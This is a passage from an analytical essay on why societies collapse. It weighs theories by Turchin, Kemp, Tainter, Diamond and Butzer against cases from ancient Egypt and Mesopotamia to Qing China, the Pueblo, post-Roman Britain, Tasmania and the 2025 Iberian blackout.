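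A forecast for Japan may provide a better test. *A Structural-Demographic Analysis of Japan* (Orlandi and Turchin, 2025) presents a stress index and projections to 2050, which Orlandi and Turchin plan to check after ten years. Because these are already published, nobody can adjust the indicators later without others noticing. However, the projections cover several policy scenarios, and with enough scenarios one is likely to match whatever happens. The test will be strongest if the researchers first establish which policies Japan adopted and then judge only the projection that assumed them.

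### Kemp's theory of extraction

Structural-demographic theory starts with a working state and explains how it breaks down. Kemp begins earlier, with the question of why people ever submitted to rulers. He uses the name "Goliath" for a set of hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control their energy and labour, and argues that three conditions make one possible:

- **Lootable resources.** Officials can see a field of grain, seize the harvest and store it. Wild foods that are scattered or spoil quickly are much harder to tax.
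- **Weapons that a few can monopolise.** Anyone can make a wooden spear, but bronze swords require scarce metal and skilled smiths, so a small group can control the supply.
- **People who cannot leave.** Egyptian farmers had desert on both sides of the Nile valley. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro had made a similar argument about the origin of states in 1970.

Kemp argues that once rulers can take a surplus, they tend to take more. Inequality grows, rivals fight over the spoils, ordinary people become poorer and less willing to defend the state, and a small group makes decisions without hearing about their effects. The state may look stronger than ever from outside, until a drought, epidemic or invasion that it would once have survived brings it down.

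The three conditions explain how states form better than they explain when states fall. The Nile valley still had grain and desert when Egypt's Old Kingdom broke up in about 2200 BCE. Those conditions help explain why new kings later reunited the country, but not why the old ones lost it. Growing inequality therefore has to explain the timing, but there is no continuous record of inequality for most ancient states. Archaeologists can compare house sizes or grave contents, but evidence from a few dates seldom shows whether inequality rose in the last century or had been high all along. Tainter's objection to blaming bad rulers also applies, since many exploitative states lasted for centuries. The short lives of very large states are consistent with Kemp's theory, but also with several others.

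He claims that many people were better off after their state fell. They no longer paid its taxes or fought its wars, and skeletons suggest that people in western Europe grew taller after the Roman Empire fell. North Africa's prosperity under the Vandals also supports his claim.

Height is a poor measure of how a whole population fared, because it leaves out those who died. Suppose that 700 people in a village average 168 centimetres and the 300 poorest average 162. If famine kills the 300, the average height rises from 166.2 to 168 although nobody has grown. Survivors may then really grow taller, because each has more land, but anyone judging only by their bones would mistake a catastrophe for progress. The historian Bryan Ward-Perkins also argued, in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), that ordinary people lost a great deal. Good pottery and tiled roofs, which even modest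 Roman households had owned, became rare in much of the west, and cattle became smaller.

The claim is most plausible for farmers who kept their land and escaped a heavy tax, and least plausible for townspeople and for places that lost most of their population, such as the southern Maya lowlands. Kemp himself does not expect a modern collapse to liberate anyone, because few people today could go back to feeding themselves.

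### Four crises that stayed mild

If elites cause breakdowns by refusing to share, elites who give something up should be able to prevent them. Hoyer and colleagues looked for examples among the 168 crises in CrisisDB and chose four in which unrest did not lead to civil war or the end of the state.

| Case | Main reforms | Outside help | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome, 494–287 BCE | Ended debt bondage; gave commoners their own officials and a say in making laws | Conquered land for new colonies | No major popular unrest for over a century; civil violence from 133 BCE |
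| England, 1819–1838 | Extended the vote; passed labour laws, with more reforms up to the 1860s | Wealth from the empire; millions emigrated | No revolution |
| Russia, 1855–1881 | Freed the serfs; reformed the courts and schools | Land from earlier conquests | Radicals killed the tsar in 1881; revolution in 1917 |
| United States, 1914–1939 | Taxed incomes; protected unions; created pensions and unemployment insurance | Earlier expansion across the continent | Low unrest until about the 1970s |

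Some powerful people supported reform in each case, though rarely out of kindness. Rome's aristocrats needed commoners to fight in their almost constant wars. John D. Rockefeller Jr. began to accept elected workers' representatives after a bloody conflict at Colorado mines he partly owned. Russia's reforms were the weakest, because Tsar Alexander II had to win over the nobles by making freed serfs pay for their land. Hoyer and colleagues point out that reform is easiest early on, when the state still has money, but that this is also when the elite gains most from leaving things alone.

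Expansion and emigration may also have helped. Rome settled poor citizens on conquered land, and Britain lifted its restrictions on emigration in the 1820s and subsidised passages to Australia and New Zealand. Both policies moved the pressure onto other people, with catastrophic results for the indigenous populations of Britain's colonies. But emigration and colonies were not enough by themselves to prevent unrest. Ireland lost a larger share of its people to emigration than England did but had more political violence, and France and Spain had revolutions despite their colonies.

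The four cases cannot show how often reform works, because the researchers picked them for their mild outcomes. The Qing carried out major reforms between 1860 and 1895 and fell anyway. Not every measure was generous, either. *Crises Averted* counts England's Poor Law of 1834 as an attempt to help the poor, but the law pushed people who could work into workhouses, and anger at it fed the Chartist movement for political rights.

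Low financial distress could also explain the mild outcomes, and more simply. Rome showed little sign of it, England had only a minor problem, and the American government had little debt before the First World War. Because the stress index multiplies its components, a low value for financial distress (F) should have kept the total low whatever the elites did. Hoyer and colleagues think the reforms made the difference, but they cannot rule out this explanation because they did not calculate full indices for the four societies.

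### Too much government or too little?

The Qing case fits the complexity claim poorly. While the population quadrupled, the number of provinces and counties stayed the same, and one count of officials fell from 2,071 in 1764 to 1,790 in 1871. Taxes were lighter than in Japan or western Europe, and administrative costs barely rose. The new spending went on wars, indemnities and late attempts at modernisation. Sandeford's formula implies that a population four times as large should have about 26 per cent more complexity, so China may have had too little government for its size.

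The averted crises also contradict Tainter's account of Byzantium, in which the empire survived by shrinking its government. Russia and the United States enlarged their bureaucracies to carry out reforms, and England paid for new welfare programmes. Tainter could answer that added complexity often works at first and becomes a burden later. England and the United States also had coal, which let them support larger governments than Rome or the Qing could.

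In other respects the theories are compatible. If returns on complexity fall, the elite has less to share and its members have more reason to fight. Elite competition can also cause returns to fall, because a ruler who creates offices to satisfy ambitious families adds salaries and paperwork without solving any problem. Conquest helps under either theory, since it brings in new resources and gives ambitious people new opportunities. A state's recovery after a conquest therefore supports both theories equally.

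To tell the two explanations apart, historians need to know who held the surplus in a state's last decades. Suppose farmers once produced a surplus of 100, split evenly between the state and the elite, and the state now gets only 30. If the elite also gets 30, the whole surplus has shrunk, as Tainter would expect. If the elite gets 70, the society is as productive as before, but the elite has taken part of the state's share. Russia before the reforms looks like the second case, since landlords' share of what peasants produced had grown at the state's expense. In China both may have happened. Merchants still had enough money to help pay for the war against the Taiping, but output per person had been falling since about 1700.

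## Environmental shocks, resource overshoot and the variety of outcomes

Droughts and famines struck Qing China in both the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, but only the later ones came with a great rise in internal war. Separating two kinds of trouble that popular accounts often mix helps explain such differences. A **shock** comes from outside, like a drought, an epidemic or an invasion. **Overshoot** happens when a society's population or economy outgrows its resources because its own techniques use them up.

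Resource overshoot is a form of technological overreach, but an environmental shock such as a ten-year drought is bad luck. In overshoot, a society harms itself with a technique that once worked, as when irrigation ruins its fields. Historians could use harvest records to distinguish the two. Yields should recover when the rain returns after a drought, but in a case of overshoot they should keep falling even in years of good weather.

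### Diamond's five factors

Diamond's *Collapse* covers both kinds of trouble in a list of five factors:

1. the damage people do to their environment
2. changes in climate
3. hostile neighbours
4. the loss of friendly trading partners
5. the society's response to its environmental problems

Diamond considers five factors in collapse: environmental damage, climate change, enemies, lost trade and the society's response to its problems. Environmental damage is overshoot, while climate change, enemies and lost trade come from outside. Diamond thinks that each of these four matters in some cases and not in others, but that the response always matters. He finds all five in medieval Greenland, where Norse settlers stripped the turf and overgrazed the pastures. The climate cooled, relations with the Inuit were hostile and fewer ships came from Norway, but the settlers kept farming in the European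 way instead of learning to hunt like the Inuit.

The list is a useful reminder of what to look for, but it is hard to test. A society that collapsed evidently didn't respond well enough, so the fifth factor will turn up in every case. The other four are common. If each were independently present in 30 per cent of all societies at any given time, 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 per cent, would have at least one, whether or not they were about to fall.

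### Do institutions decide what a shock does?

The geographer Karl Butzer agreed with Diamond that responses matter, but thought they depend mainly on the condition of the government. *Collapse, environment, and society* (Butzer 2012) distinguishes preconditions, which weaken a state over decades or centuries, from triggers, which turn that weakness into a crisis.

Egypt's Old Kingdom is one of Butzer's examples. Its kings set up temples for their own funeral cults and later let powerful courtiers do the same. The treasury paid the priests in perpetuity, and the farms attached to the temples paid no tax. By the end of Pepi II's long reign, in about 2184 BCE, much of the best land no longer produced revenue, and provincial governors had made their offices hereditary. The destruction of the port of Byblos had also cut off a profitable trade in timber, wine and oil. Low Nile floods then probably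 caused a famine. Central government broke down within a few decades, and Egypt had no single ruler again until after 2040 BCE. Butzer calls the Nile's role unproven because the evidence, from old shorelines and sediments at Lake Turkana in East Africa, dates the dry years only roughly.

Butzer concludes from his case studies that the environment mostly played a supporting role in events that began with incompetence, corruption, civil strife, invasion or epidemics. *It's Not the End of the World…*, a feature by the University of Texas at Austin, reports the same pattern in a dozen cases, from Greenland to Mexico. But invasions and epidemics are shocks too, so Butzer is playing down climate and soil rather than bad luck in general. Calling the environment's role "supporting" is also a judgement, not a measurement. If Egypt could have survived either an empty treasury or a few low floods, but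 not both, neither was the main cause.

Haldon, Chase and colleagues (2020), in *Demystifying Collapse*, explain why climate so often looks like the main cause of collapse. The cold of the Little Ice Age hurt both the Ottoman and the Spanish empires. Their decline took two or three centuries, and good records show that new technologies, rival empires and changes in world trade contributed to it, so historians don't blame the cold alone. For prehistoric societies, there are few records of anything except the weather. Writers then summarize many generations in a few sentences, which makes it seem as if a drought suddenly brought down a civilization.

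This is a good reason to distrust simple explanations of the oldest cases. Haldon and his colleagues are less convincing when they argue that the end of Roman rule in the west hardly counts as a collapse, partly because most people carried on as usual and saw the old world continuing under new rulers. People can get used to a loss without noticing it. Losing the good pottery and tiled roofs that Ward-Perkins described made people in the west poorer, whatever they thought.

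### Similar shocks, different results

Hoyer and colleagues (2023) list many societies that fared differently after similar shocks, which suggests that climate did not decide their fate. Mughal India, Ptolemaic Egypt and Ashikaga Japan all survived serious droughts. China's Tang dynasty and Russia's Romanovs fell without any obvious environmental shock.

Their comparison of England and France provides little evidence about how two societies handle the same shock. Both countries suffered failed harvests, famines and epidemics in the cold of the Little Ice Age. When the cold was severe in both, in the 1640s and 1650s, they reacted in much the same way, with serious political turmoil. Between 1789 and 1870 France had a series of revolutions and England had none, which the team attributes to lower social pressures and a more capable state in England. But the climate had improved by then, so the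 comparison is good evidence that cold did not cause the French revolutions.

A better comparison is between the early and late years of Qing China. In the eighteenth century, the government stored grain in public granaries and sent it where harvests had failed. By the nineteenth, neglect and corruption had ruined the system, and droughts no worse than earlier ones were accompanied by rebellion. The loss of the granaries doesn't fully explain the difference, because each farmer also had far less land by then.

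The Ottoman Empire shows that a state can survive even when many of its people suffer greatly. In the 1590s, the eastern Mediterranean had its longest drought in six centuries, while local elites led revolts and the Ottoman army fought foreign wars. Some regions lost half their people or more to famine, violence, flight and disease between the 1580s and the 1630s. But the government put down the revolts, kept its waterworks running and distributed supplies to people in need, and the empire lasted until the twentieth century. This was neither a state termination nor a collapse by Tainter's definition, although the worst-hit regions might meet Diamond's.

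Whether a society counts as a survivor can also depend on how long a period the historian examines. Tree rings show a severe drought in Anatolia in about 1198–1196 BCE, around the time the Hittite empire there fell, although *Severe multi-year drought coincident with Hittite collapse around 1198–1196 bc* cautions that a change in climate alone does not make a society fall. Hoyer's team counts Egypt's New Kingdom among the states that survived this period, but Butzer describes a slower failure. Egypt fought off the invaders who had destroyed its neighbours, but it lost its foreign trade and the Nile floods weakened. In 1156 BCE the royal tomb-builders went on strike because the state could not feed them. Grain eventually rose to eight times its usual price, and occasionally to 24 times. By 1075 the king was a figurehead, and native rulers did not restore the country until 664.

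Hoyer and colleagues also report that, among 26 settlements in Mesoamerica, those with more shared public infrastructure generally stayed at their height for longer. They suggest that people who benefit from a city will help to maintain it in bad times. In Blanton's sample of 30 states, however, good government added only 14 years on average, which could easily be due to chance. The two studies measure different things, the prosperity of a town and the continuity of a state's policies, so both results may be right.

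### Salt in Mesopotamian fields

Irrigation in Mesopotamia is the standard historical example of overshoot. River water contains a little salt, which stays in the soil when the water evaporates or plants take it up. If each litre carries 0.3 grams and a farmer covers a field with a metre of water every year, each hectare receives 10 million litres of water and 3 tonnes of salt a year. Rain or good drainage can wash the salt away, but southern Iraq is dry and flat. If the farmer adds more water than drains off, the groundwater rises and carries salt up to the roots.

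In 1958 the historian Thorkild Jacobsen and the archaeologist Robert McCormick Adams argued that salt had ruined the Sumerians' fields. Farmers had gradually given up wheat for barley, which tolerates more salt, and yields recorded on clay tablets fell from about 2,500 litres of grain per hectare in 2400 BCE to 900 in 1700 BCE. Marvin Powell replied in 1985 that the tablets do not show a steady decline. The region's later history also makes permanent ruin unlikely. Butzer reports that settlement was densest under the Sasanid dynasty of Persia, between 226 and 637 CE, some two thousand years after salt had supposedly destroyed the farmland.

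The Sasanids built intersecting canals around basins that farmers could flood every year. This system used water very efficiently but encouraged salt to build up. From 628 CE, great floods broke or silted up many canals, and the Tigris shifted its course and created a huge swamp that raised the groundwater. The Arab conquest of the 630s then replaced the administrators who knew the system. The new rulers dug canals to a different plan that watered less than half the old area. After 750 the Abbasid caliphs partly restored the network, but later rulers overspent and taxed farmers heavily, and the canals failed again. By 1258, when a Mongol-led army destroyed Baghdad, the region's population had fallen by as much as 95 per cent from its Sasanid peak.

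Salt made this decline worse, but floods, war and misgovernment seem to have been larger causes. Butzer argues that such land turns to desert because people stop maintaining the canals, not because the soil is beyond use. That makes the case closer to the dependence claim than to overshoot. Egypt irrigated for just as long without the same damage, because the yearly Nile flood washed the salt downstream. As with the forests of the Pacific islands, the harm depended on the place as well as the technique.

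### Could early farmers have exhausted their soil?

Farming reached Europe from Anatolia between about 7000 and 4000 BCE. In most regions the population grew quickly after the first farmers arrived and then fell within a few hundred years. The anthropologist Sean Downey, interviewed in *Hard Times Followed Booms for Europe's Ancient Farmers* (Vergano, 2013), thought soil degradation had probably led to disease and war.

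Kondor and Turchin (2024), in *Soil Fertility Depletion is not a Credible Mechanism for Population Boom/Bust Cycles*, give two mathematical reasons to doubt this. One concerns the way a resource renews itself. Fish, trees and deer breed, so a depleted stock grows slowly because few are left to reproduce. Soil nutrients come mostly from elsewhere, for instance from weathering rock, so they can return even when the soil holds very little. In the simplest form, the yearly recovery of a resource R with a natural maximum K is

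rR(1 − R/K) for a resource that breeds

r(K − R) for one that does not

where r sets the speed. When nine-tenths of the resource has gone, the first formula gives 0.09rK and the second 0.9rK, which is ten times as much. A society that lives on deer can therefore hunt them almost to nothing and starve, while one that depletes its soil gets some of the fertility back every year.

Kondor and Turchin's other reason is that early farming populations grew slowly compared with how fast soil recovers. At 1 per cent a year, a population takes about 70 years to double. If depleted soil recovers within 20 years, poorer harvests will slow the population's growth before it far exceeds what the land can feed. The population should then level off instead of booming and crashing.

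This argument treats farming technology as fixed, and it covers only nutrients. Erosion can remove soil that takes centuries to form, and salt stays in the soil without drainage. Game can also run out on land that still grows crops. *Wealth inequality in the prehispanic northern US Southwest* describes how Pueblo farmers in what is now Colorado had made deer scarce by about the eleventh century. They raised turkeys instead and fed them maize, so a bad harvest threatened their meat as well as their grain.

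Climate does not explain the European busts well either. In *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe*, Kondor, Bennett and colleagues (2023) simulated populations under the climate of the time and could not reproduce the size or timing of the cycles. Their simulations matched the cycles much better when they added conflict that became more common as the land filled up. In *Landscape of fear* (2024), the team shows that fighting need not kill many people to have this effect, because families abandon exposed areas and crowd into places that are easier to defend, where food runs short. A good match does not prove that conflict caused the busts, but it means that a population crash alone is not evidence of exhausted land.

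### The Limits to Growth

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built the most famous model of overshoot, World3, for *The Limits to Growth* (1972). It simulates the world's population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources. In the standard run, industry must use more and more of its equipment to extract resources as the best deposits run out. Eventually industry can't replace the equipment that wears out, and its output falls, followed by food production and population. "Collapse" here means a fall in production and population, because the model contains no states or institutions.

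In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's settings to fit recent data. The new version still shows overshoot and decline, but most of the peaks are higher and come a few years later. The result is only weak support for the projected decline, because the data cover a period in which the world economy was still growing, and a model that fits the growth well can still be wrong about when or whether it ends.

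The model's results depend heavily on its assumptions about technology. The standard run continues past trends without any special effort to improve. Other runs add recycling, pollution control or better harvests, but mostly as one-time improvements that growth later overtakes. In 1973 critics at the University of Sussex showed that steady annual improvement could postpone the collapse indefinitely. For example, suppose that reserves of some metal would last 100 years at the present rate of use. If the economy grows by 3 per cent a year and always needs the same amount of metal per unit of output, they will last about 46 years. If engineers also reduce that amount by 4 per cent every year, total use shrinks by about 1 per cent a year and the reserves never run out. Nobody can know in advance whether such progress will continue, so the model shows only that overshoot is possible.

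*The long-term expansion and recession of human populations* (2024) gives technology a larger role, as the cause of both the growth and the danger. New ways to produce more starchy food set off repeated waves of population growth over thousands of years. Each innovation had less effect over time, and because people's impact on their resources was delayed, some populations grew too large and then shrank sharply. This is the best support here for technological overreach, but it concerns the size and well-being of populations rather than the fall of states. Overshoot is also hard to isolate in local studies. *Towards understanding human–environment feedback loops* links the boom and bust of farmers in Chile's Atacama Desert to interactions among population, climate, warfare and the farmers' own engineering of the landscape.

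### Slowing recovery among the Pueblo farmers

Few prehistoric societies left records good enough for researchers to distinguish internal weakness from the effects of bad weather. The Pueblo societies of the American Southwest did, because the timbers in their buildings show the year people felled each tree. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, used these dates to track building activity between 500 and 1300 CE and look for the slowing recovery that Kemp mentions. Building fell sharply five times. Most of these declines came with new kinds of settlement, architecture and pottery, so the study measures social transformation and not necessarily a fall in population.

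A society that recovers slowly from a disturbance should still show its effects the following year. The team therefore removed the long-term trend from the building record and measured how much of each year's deviation from that trend carried over to the next, usually over a moving window of 60 years. This carry-over increased before four of the five transformations. Comparisons with 1,000 randomised versions of each record suggest that such a pattern would occur by chance about once in 260 times.

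Maize harvests failed in every period, often without a transformation following, and people survived some droughts that were worse than those at the end of a period. The exception was the final departure from the region in the late thirteenth century, which came during a strong climatic downturn and without a clear rise in carry-over beforehand. Scheffer's team therefore attributes it mainly to drought and other outside pressures. That conclusion is tentative, because the last period was so short that the team had to use a window of only 20 years.

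The study has other weaknesses. Tree-felling is an indirect sign of how people felt about their society. The researchers chose the end of each period by eye, and they looked for the signal only in periods that ended in a transformation, so nobody knows how often it gives a false alarm. They suggest a cause that only partly involves overshoot: as villages grew, people had to walk to more distant fields, used up what grew nearby, became more unequal and fought more.

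Even with a reliable warning, people might not know what kind of change to expect. *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation* (2016) compared two Pueblo regions, Mesa Verde and Zuni, and found that settlement sizes became more varied before major change in both. The change brought factions and violence at Mesa Verde, while at Zuni people built more inclusive ritual spaces and society remained stable.

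### No typical crisis

CrisisDB shows the same variety on a much larger scale. In December 2025, Hoyer and colleagues published their analysis of its 168 cases. They found that the consequences of a crisis were uncorrelated with one another and largely unpredictable, and concluded that there is no "typical" societal crisis. Knowing that a society had an epidemic, for example, tells us little about whether it also had a civil war. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that they could not predict the consequences from a society's size or religion, or from how recent the crisis was.

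Six records from Seshat's *Crisis Consequences* show how much the cases differ, even on just five of the outcomes.

| Crisis | Population decline | Collapse | Break-up | Uprising | Civil war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Han China, 11 BCE–9 CE | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Teotihuacan, Mexico, 500–600 | Yes | No | No | Unknown | Probably |
| Chenla, Cambodia, 706–725 | No | No | Yes | No | No |
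| Classic Maya, 800–900 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Monte Albán, Mexico, 900–1000 | No | No | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Cahokia, North America, 1200–1250 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

According to the summary of the earlier version in *What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?* (Jehn, 2024), the median crisis lasted 22 years, but some ended within a year and others lasted more than two centuries. About half involved a civil war and only about 5 per cent a collapse. Severe crises did not lead to more reform than mild ones. Reform followed 65 per cent of crises with a revolution and 23 per cent of those without one, although a new regime may count its own seizure of power as a reform.

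The outcomes may be more predictable than they appear, because gaps in the records can hide real connections. For the Maya, the coders could not establish whether there was an uprising, a civil war or an assassination. Some coding decisions are also debatable. The coders recorded no collapse for Teotihuacan, although the accompanying description mentions the city's eventual collapse.

The data also contain too few collapses for a fair test, only about eight among 168 societies (five per cent). If half of these societies had overshot their resources and this had doubled their risk of collapse, we would expect five or six collapses among them and about three among the rest. A gap that small often arises by chance. The researchers also did not test overreach itself, because territory, religion, administrative size and date do not measure soil exhaustion, tax burdens or rulers' judgement.

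### What a single cause can still explain

The CrisisDB results are strong evidence against any theory in which one cause leads every society through the same stages to the same end. If rising complexity caused most crises, for instance, those crises should share a recognisable pattern, such as a bankrupt government followed by the break-up of the state. Butzer (1982) had already warned that responses to environmental change are unpredictable because they involve too many variables.

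But a cause can be important and still be a poor predictor. Suppose that a society in crisis has a 5 per cent chance of collapse, or 10 per cent if it has overreached in some way. A forecast that an overreaching society would collapse would then be wrong nine times out of ten. Yet if half of the societies in crisis had overreached, that half would account for two-thirds of the collapses. At most, researchers can reasonably claim that overreach makes societies more vulnerable. To support even that, they would have to compare societies that suffered similar shocks and check whether those that had overreached did worse.

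The Black Death comes close to such an experiment, because it struck England and Egypt within a year or so of each other. Jehn reports that in England it led to higher incomes and more rights for workers, while Egypt's rulers responded with repression. The historian Stuart Borsch, in *The Black Death in Egypt and England* (2005), also points to irrigation. English crops relied on rain, but Egypt's depended on dikes and canals that needed a great deal of labour every year. The plague killed so many of the people who maintained them that much of the irrigation system decayed, leaving survivors with less water for their fields.

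## What happens when a society loses a technique it depends on

Egypt's irrigation decayed after the Black Death, although people still knew how to build dikes. Because the plague came first, the decay made recovery harder but did not cause the initial decline. Testing the dependence claim means working out in each case whether the technique failed before the society did, because only then could its loss have caused the collapse.

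### Three ways to lose a technique

A society can lose a technique when the specialists who practise it lose their customers. Suppose a pottery has to sell 5,000 pots a year to pay its workers, and it sells 7,000, of which the army buys 3,000. If the army leaves, the pottery closes, even though its other customers still want 4,000 pots a year. For a while, the potters could reopen it if the army came back. But if they take no apprentices and their ages are spread evenly between 20 and 60, half of them will be over 60 after 20 years, and all of them after 40. If the disruption lasts longer than a working life, there may be nobody left who knows how to make the pots.

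A broken supply network stops work much sooner. Bronze is mostly copper with some tin, and few regions have both. Once tin stopped arriving, even a skilled smith in Bronze Age Greece could only melt down old bronze.

A population can also become too small to pass on a difficult skill, even if everyone still wants the product and has the materials to make it.

### Britain after Rome

In the fourth century, ordinary households in southern Britain bought wheel-made, kiln-fired pots from large workshops that sold across whole regions, and paid with coins minted in Gaul and Italy. Bulk shipments of new coins stopped soon after 402, and Roman rule ended in about 410. Within a few decades the big potteries had closed. Most of Britain did without the potter's wheel for nearly 300 years, and nobody minted coins there again until the seventh century. Builders gave up mortar, brick and tile and worked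 mainly in timber. Robin Fleming's *The Material Fall of Roman Britain* (2021) describes people reusing old Roman pots, iron and stone because so few new ones were available.

Ward-Perkins argues that Britain ended up with a simpler economy than it had before the Romans conquered it in 43 CE, when people in the south-east already used coins and wheel-made pottery. He blames dependence on Roman workshops, which sold such good pots so cheaply that local people stopped making their own. When the workshops closed, the older skills had gone too. This is good evidence that a successful technique can eliminate the skills people would need if it failed.

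The western Roman government was short of money and soldiers and could no longer support its garrison in Britain, so the potters lost their customers. Some towns and potteries had been shrinking since the later fourth century, so the government's departure may have sped up an existing decline. Even so, the loss of techniques for making pots or tiles can't explain why Roman rule in Britain ended.

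Farming survived better than the crafts. Pollen from many parts of Britain shows that most fields did not turn back into forest, so people evidently kept working the land. They had never relied on distant specialists for most of their food.

Stone building returned to Britain with help from abroad. According to the monk Bede, the abbot Benedict Biscop brought masons from Gaul in the 670s to build a monastery at Wearmouth in northern England. He then sent for glassmakers, who taught the English their craft. Reviving these crafts required both foreigners who still had the skills and a customer to employ them. Biscop could do so because the king of Northumbria had given him a large estate.

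### The loss of Linear B

The Mycenaean palaces of Greece kept their accounts on clay tablets, in a script called Linear B. It had nearly ninety signs for syllables and others for goods such as wheat, wool and chariots. The tablets list rations, flocks, taxes and offerings to the gods, but include no letters, laws or poems. Judging by the handwriting, a few dozen people at most wrote the tablets at Pylos, one of the main palaces.

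Around 1200 BCE, fires destroyed most of the Mycenaean palaces in Greece and baked their clay Linear B tablets, preserving them. Scribes at Pylos were still keeping accounts in the palace's last months, so a loss of writing can't have caused its fall. The script disappeared because it was used almost only in the palaces. Greek potters kept using the wheel and people still spoke Greek, but Greeks did not write again until they adapted the Phoenician alphabet, probably in the eighth century BCE.

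People on Cyprus wrote in a related script in workshops and houses as well as official buildings. Cyprus went through the same troubled period, yet a descendant of its script remained in use for about another thousand years. A skill seems more likely to survive when many kinds of people use it, although Cyprus also suffered less destruction than mainland Greece.

The loss of writing probably doesn't explain why Greece took centuries to build large states again. Villagers had little use for palace accounts, and towns and trade were already growing by the time Greeks took up the alphabet. Some of the earliest alphabetic inscriptions are verses or the names of cup owners. This suggests that writing returned once people had new uses for it.

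### Too few people to learn from

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich built a model of how a skill can decline although everyone tries to learn it from the best teacher. In Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, each learner copies the most skilled person in a group of N people. A typical copy is worse than the original by an amount α. But the results vary, by an amount β, and a few learners do better than their teacher through luck or experiment. A larger group has more chances of producing such a learner, whom everyone can then copy. The average skill changes in each round of learning by

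−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where ln N is the natural logarithm of N. Setting this to zero gives the smallest group that can maintain the skill:

N = e^(α/β − 0.577)

A skill is hard to maintain if learners' copies are usually much worse than the original (a large α) and rarely vary enough to produce a lucky improvement (a small β). If α/β is 7, the skill declines in any group of fewer than about 620 learners. The table shows what would happen if a group shrank from 4,000 learners to 800.

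| Difficulty (α/β) | Learners needed | Change with 4,000 learners | Change with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 230 | +2.9β | +1.3β |
| 7 | 620 | +1.9β | +0.3β |
| 8 | 1,670 | +0.9β | −0.7β |

The smaller group would keep improving at the two easier skills while it lost the hardest.

Henrich used the model to explain what happened in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, about 4,000 people lived there. Henrich puts the number of learners at about 800, leaving out children and the oldest adults and assuming that men and women learned different skills. The Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools, while people across the strait had hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and barbed spears. At one Tasmanian site, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago and one for every 15 about 3,000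 years later. Bone tools then disappeared. Stone tools became somewhat finer over the same period, as the model predicts for an easier skill.

Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave up tools that didn't suit their climate. Henrich replies that people in Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, lived in a similar or harsher climate and used bows, nets, barbed spears and bone tools. Their population was at least twice as large as Tasmania's, and they had contact with bigger groups to the north.

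Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and the Tasmanian example. They say that bone points are the only kind of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone. After giving up bone points, the Tasmanians still made woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make. If they had lost the points because there were too few learners, they should have lost the canoes first.

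Vaesen's team also doubts that people usually copy the best person available, because children in small societies learn many skills from their parents. Henrich had considered this, and in his equations some copying from parents slows the change but doesn't alter the number of learners needed. However, he assumed that people still copy the best person some of the time, and that copying from parents causes no loss on average. People can also make up for a lack of gifted teachers by practising more, which his model doesn't include.

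Evidence from other societies is mixed. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that larger populations had more varied and complex tools in a sample of 40 farming and herding groups. But Vaesen's team counted eight studies that tested population size alongside another explanation, such as environmental risk, and only two supported the link. Larger societies also have more specialists, which could explain the difference in tools. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) found that population size matters much less in models of tool complexity if complexity is defined as how strongly a tool's parts depend on one another.

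The model therefore plausibly explains how a skill could disappear, but Tasmania is weak evidence for it. Nobody has measured α or β for any of the tools. Tasmanian society also did not collapse, since people lived on the island for about ten thousand years after the sea cut them off.

The number of learners can also be much smaller than the population. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* shows that when many people learn from one teacher, a skill can evolve as it would in a far smaller population. A country of 50 million may have only a few hundred people who can repair a certain kind of turbine, and most of them may have trained at the same company.

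### Failures that spread quickly

Skills usually take decades to disappear, but a modern supply network can fail in minutes. The American sociologist Charles Perrow explained why in *Normal Accidents* (1984). A system has "tight coupling" when there is too little spare time or stock between steps for people to stop a fault from spreading. A town whose shops receive food every morning is tightly coupled to its suppliers, while a town with a year's grain in store is only loosely coupled to its fields.

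Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues apply this idea to the world economy in *Synchronous failure* (2015). They think global systems have become more alike and more closely connected, so crises in several of them can break out together, worsen one another and spread. Their main example is 2008. Oil rose from $90 a barrel to nearly $150 in the first half of the year. Many Americans in distant suburbs could then no longer afford both their mortgage and their drive to work, and their defaults weakened banks around the world.

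The example shows that such links are possible, but not that oil caused the banking crisis. American mortgage defaults had been rising since 2006, and Homer-Dixon's team acknowledges that researchers disagree about what set off the crisis. The team also says that connections can help with repairs. Central banks halted the panic by coordinating with one another and injecting trillions of dollars.

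The blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal is a clearer case of tight coupling. According to *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026), power began to swing back and forth across the grid shortly after noon. Operators calmed the largest swings by reconnecting ten transmission lines and reducing exports to France, but both measures raised the voltage. Solar and wind plants then began to disconnect, many of them to protect themselves from high voltage. These plants had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each disconnection raised it further and caused others to disconnect. About 55 million people lost power less than 90 seconds after the first plants disconnected.

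An automatic defence system cut off some customers, which helps when there is too little power. Here it raised the voltage further, although Bialek says the blackout would have happened anyway. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found no single root cause. One problem was that Spanish operators had to connect voltage-lowering equipment by hand, and only about 58 per cent of it was connected at 12:32.

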